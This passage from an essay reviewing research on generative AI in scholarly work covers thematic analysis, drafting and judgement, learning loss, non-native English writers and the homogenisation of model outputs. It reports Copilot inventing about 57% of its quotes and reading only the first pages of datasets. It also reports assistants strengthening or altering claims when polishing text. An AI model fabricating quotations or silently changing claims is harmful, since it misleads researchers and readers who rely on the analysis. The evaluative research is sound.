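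Cohen then showed the work to his wife, who studies early childhood programmes. She found the data mostly correct but the claims about trends and effects clumsy and too broad. She also knew how child-care centres differ in practice from what state policy says, which Claude couldn't learn from the statutes. This is one report and one reader, and Cohen didn't test what an expert could have produced with Claude's help. Still, the errors were in the interpretation, and Cohen couldn't see them. The historian searching a thousand letters would have the same trouble spotting errors about any estate whose rent book nobody had read.

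Cohen's essay also complicates Burzlaff's advice about style. Cohen has given Claude access to more than two million words of his writing, and says it could now write new pieces very much in his voice. What a historian must do to sound unlike a machine therefore keeps changing. The advice to keep awkward testimony doesn't have this weakness.

### When the analyst's reading is the method

Researchers who interview people have had a sharper version of this dispute. Many use thematic analysis, in which they read the transcripts until they know them well, label passages with short descriptions called codes, group the codes into themes, refine the themes, and write them up. Some teams have two people code the same transcripts and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality.

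Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, reject that standard. In a passage quoted by Glessmer (2026), they describe the researcher's subjectivity as "a resource for research" and deny that coding can be accurate, because "meaning is not fixed within data". In the account of the academic who was "kicked out" after a diagnosis, a researcher who has hidden an illness from an employer might hear a warning about disclosure, while a colleague might hear an accusation against the university. Neither has made a coding error, but each should examine how their own experience and assumptions led them to that reading, and argue for it from the interviews.

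If this engagement is the method, it is hard to see how a researcher could delegate it to AI. In the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries argue that humans should do this kind of research because generative AI predicts text statistically without understanding it, and so can't make meaning. They consider AI inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

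The letter's signatories also object to AI's harm to the environment and to workers who filter toxic content. In *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, Glessmer quotes them describing this objection as more ethical than methodological, though they see the two as connected. The objection would apply equally to asking a model to correct commas, so it can't explain why reflexive analysis in particular should be off limits.

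Several published replies accept much of the criticism but reject the ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare generative AI to the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes, and think it can support reflexive analysis if the researcher keeps close control. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but thinks they count heavily against analysis led by AI and much less against analysis led by a person who uses it.

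In *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer make the more technical reply that "generative AI" covers many different models, including open ones that researchers can run on their own computers and configure for a project. They agree that asking ChatGPT for themes and accepting the answer is bad practice. Instead, they suggest that researchers analyse some of the interviews themselves and compare the result with a model-assisted analysis, or ask a model for rival readings and for cases that contradict a theme.

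### Copilot and human analysts on the same interviews

Tanisha Jowsey, the letter's lead author, had also tested Copilot with Stapleton and other colleagues. For *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), they took five health-related datasets that human researchers had already analysed and published. In September 2024 they uploaded each one to Copilot with a single prompt asking for every step of a thematic analysis and a report of four to eight themes within 800 words. Copilot took from one to about two minutes.

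On average, 57.5% of the quotes in Copilot's reports didn't exist in the data, compared with 14.8% of those in the human researchers' papers. (One sentence in the article gives 44.5% and 20.5%, but those are the standard deviations.) The human figure is probably too high, because one team had deposited only 15 of its 54 interviews and the missing quotes may come from the others. All 14 of Copilot's quotes from that team's interviews were accurate, but judging by the averages, about three-quarters of its quotes from the other four datasets were invented.

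Copilot took most of its themes and quotes from the first two or three pages, even though some datasets were more than 150 pages long. Two human teams had studied how social context shaped people's language, which the prompt hadn't asked Copilot to do, and its themes had little in common with theirs. In the other three cases, the overlap was reasonable. For example, Copilot and the researchers each produced five themes for a study of Indian health workers during the pandemic, and three were similar.

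De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the design of the test and compares it to judging a musician by the first sound they make on a new instrument. To show that a better procedure works, De Paoli reanalysed one of the five datasets, in which 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners talked about parenting. Copilot had found eight themes about the parents and none about the practitioners. De Paoli used GPT-4o, already an old model, to code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes and then group the results into themes.

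This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. De Paoli matched these, at least loosely, to nine of the 11 main themes in the published study, and a further run on all the interviews together found a tenth, the impact of trauma. De Paoli also checked 21 of the 273 quotes and traced every one to the transcripts, though GPT-4o had shortened four. In one, it joined "never any childcare" to "we need to be able to provide" without marking the 14 words it had cut.

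The reanalysis makes it hard to attribute Copilot's invented quotes to language models in general. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the procedure rather than the change of model. A sample of 21 with no fabrications is also compatible with a fabrication rate of up to about 13%. De Paoli already knew the published themes, and the prompt for the run that found trauma requested a number of sub-themes close to the number the human analysts had found.

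The count makes the themes look more alike than they are. De Paoli matched the human researchers' sub-theme about parents coping by putting up a façade to "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", and their theme in which practitioners saw a "lack of insight" to "Professional Support Challenges". The human researchers' labels make claims about the parents that another researcher could dispute, while GPT-4o's labels name topics, much as "wartime trauma" does for Luisa D. Some of the underlying codes may have been more specific, but a researcher who worked only from the themes would find little to dispute.

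AI models can also be more interpretive than human researchers. In *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared Copilot's analysis of 23 interviews about assessment in medical training with their own earlier analysis. The researchers had agreed to record an emotion only if the participant named it. Copilot went beyond what participants said and listed a platform's lack of user-friendliness as a negative emotion. The researchers found its analysis more interpretive than theirs, but less detailed and nuanced.

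Dhanoa and colleagues also asked Copilot to apply other methods, including grounded theory, and to take on different roles. The results barely changed, even when they told it to answer as a five-year-old. So a researcher who names a method in a prompt can't assume the model has followed it. The same people carried out both analyses and the comparison, which leaves room for bias. Other models may also follow such instructions better.

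### Poor output or delegation?

Everyone in this dispute would count an invented quote as a failure, but they disagree about whether matching human analysts' themes counts as success. James Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, cites a study of 371 classroom discussion transcripts in which AI agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time about pupils' reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research. One reader replied that anyone who uses agreement between coders to judge reflexive analysis has misunderstood it.

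The reader is right about the method, but that also weakens the case against Copilot. If two good analysts can find different themes in the same interviews, a model's failure to reproduce the human themes isn't evidence that it did badly. Jowsey and Stapleton's team measured the overlap between Copilot's themes and the human ones, even though they say replication isn't the goal of qualitative research. Their findings that Copilot invented quotes and left pages unread are much stronger evidence against it.

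De Paoli asks only whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's, and would accept a negative verdict from a well-designed test. No test result would change the signatories' minds, because they define reflexive analysis as requiring a reflexive human. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship*, a 2025 article, objects to placing a model between researchers and the people they study at all, as well as to poor output. Showing that the output is good would not answer these objections, because the researcher still would not have done the interpretive work.

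Burzlaff makes both kinds of objection. A better summary of Luisa D.'s testimony would resolve his complaint about the cut finger, but not his objection that historical writing a machine can do "was never historical enough", because by that standard any task a machine succeeded at would not have been properly historical.

An objection to delegation can be reasonable without being testable. But it settles only who did the analysis, and readers of a study of disabled academics also want to know whether the account is faithful and contains new observations. The definition alone also doesn't justify a ban that extends to initial coding. To justify that, the signatories need the factual claim that researchers who start from generated codes engage less with the interviews, even if they later read every page.

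Some findings hint at the opposite. Goh reports that in the classroom study, the AI counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed the anecdote, and the disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Jenner and colleagues report in *Using large language models for narrative analysis* that models added insights to a human analysis. In both cases, the researchers had a human reading to compare with the model's.

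Researchers could test whether the order matters by having some analysts code a set of interviews before seeing a model's codes, and others start from the model's codes. All the analysts would then receive a new interview that contradicts the most obvious theme. If those who started from the model's codes revised their themes as readily as the others, the case for banning AI from initial coding would be much weaker.

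## What an author may lose by starting from a generated draft

Suppose an economic historian has two possible explanations for her archival findings. One is familiar from the literature, and the other is unfamiliar but accounts for a document that the first can't explain. Before putting the problem into her own words, she asks a language model for a draft, and it produces a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still change every sentence, but she is now revising a finished text instead of building an account from the documents.

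Johan Fourie's *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026) opens with this invented case. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, argues that writing produces both a manuscript and the judgement its author brings to the next one. An assistant can improve the manuscript while weakening the judgement, and a reader who sees only the manuscript can't tell that this has happened.

### Seven tasks within writing

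Fourie thinks arguments about delegating "writing" go wrong because the word covers at least seven tasks.

| Task | What it involves | Fourie's view of delegating it |
|---|---|---|
| Inscription and transcription | Putting settled content into grammatical sentences | Often acceptable |
| Externalisation | Making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect | Costly when the author is learning or discovering something |
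| Candidate generation | Producing alternative claims, structures, examples and wordings | Useful only if the author has criteria for comparing them |
| Revision and criticism | Finding faults and changing the account | People and models may work well together |
| Selection and verification | Deciding what is supported, important and attributable | The author remains accountable |
| Narrative design | Choosing the causal story, emphasis, order and examples | Part of judgement, because it changes what readers believe |
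| Deliberate practice | Building the ability to do all this later | Today's manuscript can't show what it is worth |

The historian asked the assistant for the first task, which includes correcting "suggest" to "suggests" in the passage about the Irish farmer. When the assistant replaces fear of a higher rent with pride, it changes the interpretation, which belongs to the sixth task. Fourie accepts that the tasks overlap in practice, since changing a word can reveal a missing step in the argument.

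### From five versions to twenty

Generated drafts have an obvious advantage, which Fourie describes with a simple model. He treats an argument as a search among candidate versions. The author learns how good each version is only by writing it out and checking it against the evidence. If a version takes c_v hours to produce and c_s hours to check, an author with B hours can examine

n = B / (c_v + c_s)

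versions. Suppose she has forty hours, and a serious reformulation takes seven hours to write and one to check. She can examine five. If a model cuts the writing time to one hour, she can examine twenty. Each version still takes an hour to check, so even instant drafts would only raise the number to forty.

Extra versions help less and less, because each one helps only if it is better than the best so far. For example, if each version were equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 100, the best of n versions would score 100n/(n + 1) on average, which is 83 for five versions, 95 for twenty and 98 for forty. These gains also depend on the versions being different. If the model's twenty versions were five ideas, each in four wordings of equal quality, the best would still score only 83 on average.

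This calculation assumes that the author recognises the best version when she sees it, and that having an AI write the drafts doesn't affect how well she judges them. The rest of the model covers ways these assumptions could fail.

### Judgement as a stock

Economists often treat skill as a stock that people build through practice and lose through disuse. Fourie applies this to scholarly judgement. In simplified form, an author's judgement in the next period is

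J_next = (1 − δ)J + L(g, r, v, f),

where J is current judgement and δ is the share that fades in each period. L is what the author gains from four activities: putting an idea into her own words (g), revising it (r), checking it against sources (v) and receiving feedback (f).

An author who asks a model for an account before forming her own does less of the first activity, and perhaps less of all four, because a finished answer leaves her with less to do. If she writes her own account and then asks for help with the English, she may lose nothing. Criticism from a model could even improve her judgement, since feedback is scarce and many students submit an essay once and never revise it.

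How much a loss of judgement matters depends on who is assessing the work. An editor deciding on one submission has little reason to care what its author will be able to do next year, but a university has strong reason to care what its first-year students will be able to do.

Losing a skill is sometimes worthwhile. Fourie recalls Plato's story of King Thamus, who warned that writing would weaken people's memories. Thamus was partly right, but writing also let people follow arguments too long to hold in their heads. Giving up judgement in the same way is a problem, though, because an author needs it to tell whether the generated draft is any good.

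### The draft as a reference point and a default

Even an author with good judgement may rate alternatives partly by how closely they resemble the first draft she read. Fourie expresses this as

perceived quality = true quality + α × similarity to the first draft + random error,

where α is larger when the author is less certain. Suppose the historian with the farmer's letter starts from a generated draft about pride. On the evidence, the pride version deserves a score of 60 and the rent-book version 70. Let α be 15, and let similarity to the draft be 1 for the pride version and 0.2 for the other. Leaving random error aside, the historian perceives scores of 75 and 73, and chooses pride.

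Writing more versions may not help, because the author overrates all those that resemble the draft. It can even make the result worse if the author prefers the familiar account to every original one and the familiar account is worse on average. Each new version is then another chance for the author to write the familiar account and choose it. Random errors in judgment don't have this effect, because they don't favour any particular version.

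A generated draft also means that an author who does nothing has a plausible article instead of a blank page, and has to decide to reject it. Stopping early can be sensible, since a good draft leaves less to gain from more work. But Fourie predicts that authors will stop earlier than they would think right on reflection, because rejecting a draft takes hard thought now and the benefit comes later. Suppose another attempt would take two hours and produce an improvement worth three hours of work. A patient author would make the attempt, but one who discounts later benefits by 40% would value the improvement at 1.8 hours and keep the draft.

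Fourie says both effects are untested for scholars, and his evidence comes from other settings. In one experiment, engineers who saw an example design copied its features, including flaws they had been warned about. Across 58 studies, default options shifted people's choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, so a historian who already knows what to argue should be the least affected. Slanted autocomplete can shift writers' opinions, but the researchers attribute this to writing in support of a position, a different mechanism.

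There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. In the economic theory behind the reference-point equation, a first draft can also help an uncertain author by giving them something definite to compare with. Fourie also assumes that the effect is larger for authors with weaker judgement, which he says is a conjecture.

### What pupils could do once the tool was gone

The closest experiment on lost skill involved school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of pupils, who practised with GPT-4, with a tutoring version of it, or without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions.

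Pupils who practised with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils who used a tutoring version, which gave hints but withheld the answers, solved 127% more practice problems and then did about as well on the test as pupils who had practised without AI.

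Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used ordinary GPT-4 as a "crutch", and most of the pupils' requests were for answers, not explanations. The hints largely prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice did not carry over to the test. Performance with an assistant is therefore a poor guide to learning, even when the assistant is carefully designed. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. An author who feels that a generated draft hasn't affected her judgement could be making the same mistake.

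The test covered material the pupils were still learning, so the 17% measures learning they missed. It doesn't show that people lose skills they already have, which would be the greater worry for an experienced historian. The experiment was also short, and a mathematics problem usually has one right answer.

Evidence about writing is less direct. Fourie cites a 2020 analysis of 56 school experiments, in which writing about science, social studies or mathematics improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies. This supports the view that writing builds understanding. But the experiments didn't separate drafting a first account from revising it, checking it or getting feedback, so they can't show which of these an author could safely leave to an AI assistant.

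Two studies from 2025 reached different results on motivation. Wu and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,562 people and found that working with a model improved performance, but left people less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Fan and colleagues found no loss of motivation, though they warn of "metacognitive laziness", meaning that learners rely on the tool instead of thinking for themselves. A drop in motivation wouldn't by itself show that people reason worse. It could matter over time if authors who enjoy writing less also practise it less, but Fourie calls that link a conjecture too. In a FutureEd piece about a 2026 working paper on mathematics, a researcher raises the unproven concern that a similar "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing.

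Fourie says what would prove him wrong. Suppose some authors receive a generated draft first, while others get help only after their own attempt. If the first group later writes as well without the tool as the second, and doesn't converge more on the draft's framing, the losses he describes are small. The comparison would have to follow authors over time, because the quality of an assisted text doesn't show what its author has learned.

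### Do scholars need to write their own sentences?

Some scholars would reject the division of writing into tasks. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that content and expression can't be separated, because authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, makes a similar point against authors who claim that the idea was theirs and the model only expressed it. O'Sullivan argues that a thought is much vaguer before it is written down than it seems afterward.

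In the case of the farmer's letter, a historian who writes that the father feared the agent would learn of the money has to ask how the agent could have learned of it. Perhaps the father would have had to cash a bank draft in the local town, where people talked. If there is no evidence in the papers of how the agent could have found out, the argument has a gap. The historian notices it by trying to write the sentence, and probably wouldn't notice it while editing a generated draft about pride.

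Fourie accepts that writing forms content, which is why he counts judgement as a second product of writing. He also concedes that his formula for n, the number of versions, treats drafting time and judging time as separate, a separation McCloskey doubts. He therefore limits the formula to tasks in which drafting and judging hardly affect each other, such as describing a settled method. It fits original arguments from unsettled evidence worst, so the jump from five versions to twenty is least reliable for interpretive argument. A historian may learn much more from seven hours of writing a version than from one hour of producing it with a model.

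Keskinturk (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence in Scholarly Writing*, doubts that writing has a special role in thinking. Scholars also think by arguing at workshops, sketching on whiteboards and staring at regression tables, and a conversation with a model is similar. A finished article doesn't show the framings that its author dropped or never considered, and a model makes them easier to explore. This is a good reason to ask a model for alternative framings, but a weaker reason to ask for a draft, which usually contains only one.

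Writing makes it harder for some people to think. In *The Toxic Simplicity of "Writing is Thinking"*, Webb-Davies describes having executive dysfunction and working-memory deficits, and says that writing nearly ended their academic career. Webb-Davies accepts that writing is thinking for many people, but says that parts of the process block thought for many others. McCloskey's observation could still be right about people who think by writing, but a rule that everyone must compose their own prose would exclude some people who can work out an argument by other means.

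A dispute from spring 2026 is more about what writers owe readers. Daniel Kodsi, who edits *The Philosophers' Magazine*, compared drafting with AI to using a dictionary, an editor or a style guide. He argued that the purpose of writing is to communicate, "not to display the unaided workings of an individual mind", so who first produced a sentence matters less than whether it is true or useful. He extended this to scholarship: "What matters is the research, not the researcher."

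Thomas Basbøll, who teaches and coaches academic writing, replied in *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026). He argues that good ideas would circulate without publication, through seminars, working papers and emails, and that the main purpose of publishing is to expose researchers to criticism from people who know the subject. If the methods were wrong, the researcher has to change them. Writing their own paragraphs prepares scholars for this, because someone who has worked out how their claims connect can give up one without abandoning the rest.

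Basbøll gives a good reason to expect authors to understand and answer for every step of their reasoning, but this doesn't mean they must compose every sentence. A historian who has a model translate an argument she worked out herself can defend it as well as before. An author who started from a generated draft might also be able to defend its argument after working through the reasoning. Basbøll's claim that people do this best by writing is about psychology, and he says he could be wrong.

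In July 2026, Kodsi's magazine published *Against AI Exceptionalism*, an essay with ChatGPT 5.4 as its named author. It repeats, almost word for word, the sentence about "the unaided workings of an individual mind" that Basbøll had quoted from Kodsi in April. By Kodsi's standard this hardly matters, because readers can assess the argument whoever wrote it. But a reader who finds a mistake can't get the essay's author to learn from the correction. The model was due to be withdrawn from public use two weeks later, according to the note at the end, so any reply would have to come from the editor.

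### What English costs

A rule that scholars must write their own sentences would burden some of them much more than others. For *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. The table compares those who had published only one paper in English, and groups the non-native speakers by the general level of English in their countries.

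| | Native speakers | Moderate English proficiency | Low English proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to write a paper in English (median) | – | 51% | 30% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of the English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often or always told to improve the English when revising | 3% | 43% | 43% |

These figures rely on the scientists' own estimates and recollections. The survey included only people who had published in English as first author, so it missed anyone the language barrier had stopped from doing so. The extra writing time disappeared among more experienced researchers.

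Not all researchers can pay for an editor. Japanese researchers tended to use professional editing services, but nobody checked most of the papers by researchers from poorer countries with low English proficiency. A cheap AI assistant could help these researchers a lot, but Fourie notes that poor infrastructure and high connection costs keep many researchers in Africa from using AI tools.

Fourie gives the example of a second-language researcher who takes three hours to write a page that a native speaker writes in one, which is far more than the typical difference in the survey. If a reformulation takes 51% longer to write, the seven hours in his earlier example become about ten and a half. In forty hours, the second-language author can then examine three or four versions, while a native speaker can examine five. With a model, each could examine twenty. The second-language author gains more,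 provided that she can judge English drafts as accurately as a native speaker can.

Larger datasets fit this prediction but don't establish it. Fourie cites Kusumegi and colleagues, who looked for signs of AI assistance in more than two million preprints. After authors apparently began using a model, their monthly output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive. In two of the three archives, the rise was about 89% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%.

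Some of the apparent rise in output may be an artefact. Nobody has checked whether the detector Kusumegi and colleagues used mistakes second-language prose for generated text. They also dated each author's adoption from the first month with a flagged paper. Authors are more likely to have a paper flagged in a month when they post several, so output can seem to rise on adoption even if the flags are meaningless. Critics confirmed this by assigning placebo flags. Counting papers also doesn't measure whether their arguments improved.

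### One's own account first

Fourie's proposed routine is meant to spare authors the extra work of writing in a second language while keeping the practice that builds judgement. Before asking for any prose, the author writes down the research question, the main claim, the evidence, the causal story and what remains uncertain. This account needn't be elegant, and she could presumably write it in her first language or dictate it. Amano and colleagues found that non-native speakers would need less time to write a paper in their own language than native English speakers take to write one in English, so this step could be quite quick for them.

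Next, the author asks the model for several incompatible explanations, and for the evidence that would distinguish them, before polishing any. Seeing competing explanations should leave her less attached to any one of them than she would be to a single finished account. She checks the claims against the sources herself, preferably before seeing which explanation the model ranks highest. The model can then help with the English.

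Fourie presents these steps as hypotheses, and the closest evidence for the first is discouraging. In an experiment by Barron and Fries, advisers offered causal explanations of data that the people they advised could also see. Having people reason privately beforehand reduced the advisers' influence only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance. Warning them about bias and disclosing the advisers' incentives reduced it much more, although warnings did not measurably protect people writing with slanted autocomplete. Private reasoning may help a historian who has spent months with the sources more than someone looking at unfamiliar data, but that also needs testing.

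The evidence for checking is somewhat better. In a study of decisions about nutrition, people relied less on wrong AI recommendations when the interface made them think the recommendation through. The benefit was uneven, and people disliked these interfaces, so authors may well skip an optional check. Fourie cites no test of asking for rival explanations before polishing.

The routine also suits experienced scholars better than students. Beginners often learn more from worked examples than from unaided attempts, so a student who has never written a historical argument may need to see a few first. Fourie discloses that he himself used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to draft and revise his article and to help with its mathematics, but he doesn't say whether he wrote his own account first.

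Software could enforce part of the routine. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes Writor, an assistant that helps writers set goals, comments on their drafts and discusses the comments, but doesn't write passages for them to copy. Its design follows university writing centres, where tutors try to improve the writer more than the text. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor and considered its approach to feedback at least as good as that of commercial chatbots. Educators who were sceptical of AI supported it most strongly. The reviewers' approval is a reason to try such a tool with students, but it doesn't show that anyone would learn more from it.

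To protect a paper's argument, Rudkin (2026) suggests in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* that authors draw up a "claim-preservation contract" before anyone revises the text. It lists the claims the author may make, the claims the evidence rules out, the limits of what can be inferred, the qualifications that must stay, and any terms that aren't interchangeable. When demands conflict, verified evidence takes priority, followed by the contract, the journal's requirements, and finally house style.

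In Rudkin's invented example, people who had contact with a programme were less likely to drop out later, but they weren't randomly assigned to it. The contract allows "was associated with" and prohibits "reduced". An editor who wants a shorter text proposes cutting the sentence that explains why the study can't show cause and effect, but it stays because the contract lists it as a required qualification. The author can still change the claim after new analysis or a change of mind, but must then update the contract openly instead of treating the change as a stylistic edit.

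For the farmer's letter, the contract could allow the claim that the refusal "suggests" fear of a higher rent, but prohibit the word "shows". It would also record that the evidence covers two neighbours in 1850 and that no document states the father's motive. A historian who checks the revision against this list should notice if the assistant has strengthened the verb or changed the motive from fear to pride.

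Rudkin acknowledges not having tested whether the framework improves manuscripts. Belem and colleagues found that models often change a claim's certainty even when told to keep it, so giving the contract to the assistant probably wouldn't be enough, and the author would have to make the comparison.

The contract is also only as good as the judgement behind it. Rudkin describes a related framework by Nussbaum and Bekerman in which AI may only diagnose problems in a draft that a person has already written. Rudkin's own framework has no such rule, so a historian could start from the generated draft about pride, list pride as the authorised claim, and then use the contract to reject a colleague's suggestion about the rent book.

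## Whether shared assistants narrow a whole body of writing

If one historian settles on pride as the explanation, scholarship suffers little as long as another argues for the rent-book explanation. But many historians now ask a few similar models for help. If most of these historians start from drafts about pride, nobody may publish the rent-book explanation, even if the assistance improves the writing in every article.

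### How better texts can add up to less variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model raised the ratings of individual short stories but made the stories more alike. The ratings didn't capture this similarity because each one applied to a single story. Referees also judge one article at a time, so they wouldn't notice a similar loss of variety across articles.

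For a field, average similarity probably matters less than whether anybody proposes the unusual reading at all. Suppose a hundred historians write about the farmer's letter, and each has a 2% chance of arguing for the rent book. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If assistants cut each historian's chance of arguing a particular interpretation to 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred articles argues it falls from 87% to 63%. The average similarity of the articles would barely change, since nearly all of them argue something else either way. Faster writing could make up for the loss, because two hundred articles at 1% each bring the chance back to 87%.

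This calculation treats the historians as independent, which may be wrong if they share an assistant. If the assistant doesn't suggest the rent book to one of them, it probably won't suggest it to the others. And if, as Fourie predicts, authors overrate versions that resemble the first draft they read, similar first drafts would lead to similar articles.

### Why models give similar answers

Much of the convergence seems to come from late in training, when developers adjust a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that a model's answers stay varied when it learns from example answers but become less varied when it learns from preferences. After preference training, all of a model's answers to a question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. This is not a problem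 when a question has one right answer, but the same training also affects questions that have several.

Raters contribute to this by favouring typical answers over less typical ones that are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes* points out that collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, since a model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn this preference too. A rater who hasn't seen the rent book would probably prefer the explanation that the farmer was proud.

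Convergence can also have a specific source. Hamilton and Mimno examined an open model that kept writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias, and traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

Using models from several companies may not make writing much more varied, because developers train on overlapping data. Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026) describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 models took the same verbal creativity tests as 102 people. A single model did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers resembled one another far more than the people's did.

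*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It reports that models repeat themselves and also give responses similar to those of other developers' models. In its main example, 25 models each responded 50 times to "Write a metaphor involving time". The paper concluded that the responses formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

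Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They found one dominant image and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They don't dispute that the answers are concentrated, but they point out that Jiang and colleagues never asked people for metaphors, and many people might have chosen a river too.

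If the answers form a long tail rather than two clusters, a better prompt may be enough to bring out the unusual ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made responses more varied. Convergence also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes* reports that on some datasets, some models produce more varied text than the human writing it is meant to match.

### Writing style

The evidence for narrowing is strongest for style. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts written before ChatGPT was released. They scored the complexity of the writing in each text before and after. Polishing reduced the variance in these scores by 21–50%, depending on the dataset and model.

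The top of that range came when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. When the models rephrased abstracts, the variance fell by 21% to 29%. When Llama 3 was asked only to correct an abstract's syntax and grammar, the variance rose by about 23%, although this increase wasn't statistically significant in the main test.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked published writing from 2018 onwards. Computer-science abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT's release, and did so nearly three times as fast afterwards. When a detector flagged more abstracts as AI-written, variance tended to fall some months later. In local news, variance dropped sharply when ChatGPT came out, but the share of flagged articles didn't predict later changes. The timing is consistent with assistants making writing more uniform, though changes in who published and what they wrote about could also have contributed.

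A study of one research community found no lasting convergence. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the vocabulary grew more varied. A varied vocabulary doesn't rule out convergence, since every author could adopt the same larger set of words. The amount of phrasing the papers shared, which is more direct evidence, began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back to its historical level by 2026.

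Words typical of AI writing also peaked at CHI around 2024 and then became rarer. Authors may have learned to remove them, or newer models may use them less. Sourati and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the models they used for rewriting are even older, so the convergence they measured may have weakened since.

### Does polishing keep the content?

Sourati and colleagues report that polishing kept the texts' core content, but Abdulhai and colleagues found edits that reversed a reason or softened a conclusion. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how Sourati and colleagues measured content. They compared embeddings of each text before and after rewriting, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

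A score like that is good evidence that an abstract still describes the same research, but poor evidence that it still makes a particular claim, given Adeola's results with near-copies that contain a false fact.

The same weakness can exaggerate convergence. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

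### The points that essays make

In an early experiment, Padmakumar and He (2023, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*) had participants write argumentative essays of about 300 words on topics such as the most important things students learn at school. Some wrote alone, some with suggestions from a basic language model, and others with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike and reduced the variety of their words and content.

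Two assistants might offer more variety than one. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested this with 247 people, who each had five minutes to write an argumentative essay and five for a creative one. One group wrote alone. A second group had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which commented briefly as they wrote. A third had both models, in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

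A third model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers calculated the average similarity of the points within each group. The average was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small. Essays improved by about the same amount with one assistant as with two.

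Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more diversity than one. Diversity was higher with two, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.065). The pair also combined two models with two specialised roles, so even a significant difference wouldn't show which of these mattered. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, which is a real drawback in a five-minute task but might matter less over months of work on an article.

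The wording of a request may matter as much as the number of assistants. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to revise 1,375 student essays under three different prompts. The first was simply to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and make the paragraphs more coherent, while keeping the student's perspective. The third let the model rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version on several five-point scales.

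Inoshita and colleagues measured narrowing as

H = 1 − (variance after revision ÷ variance before).

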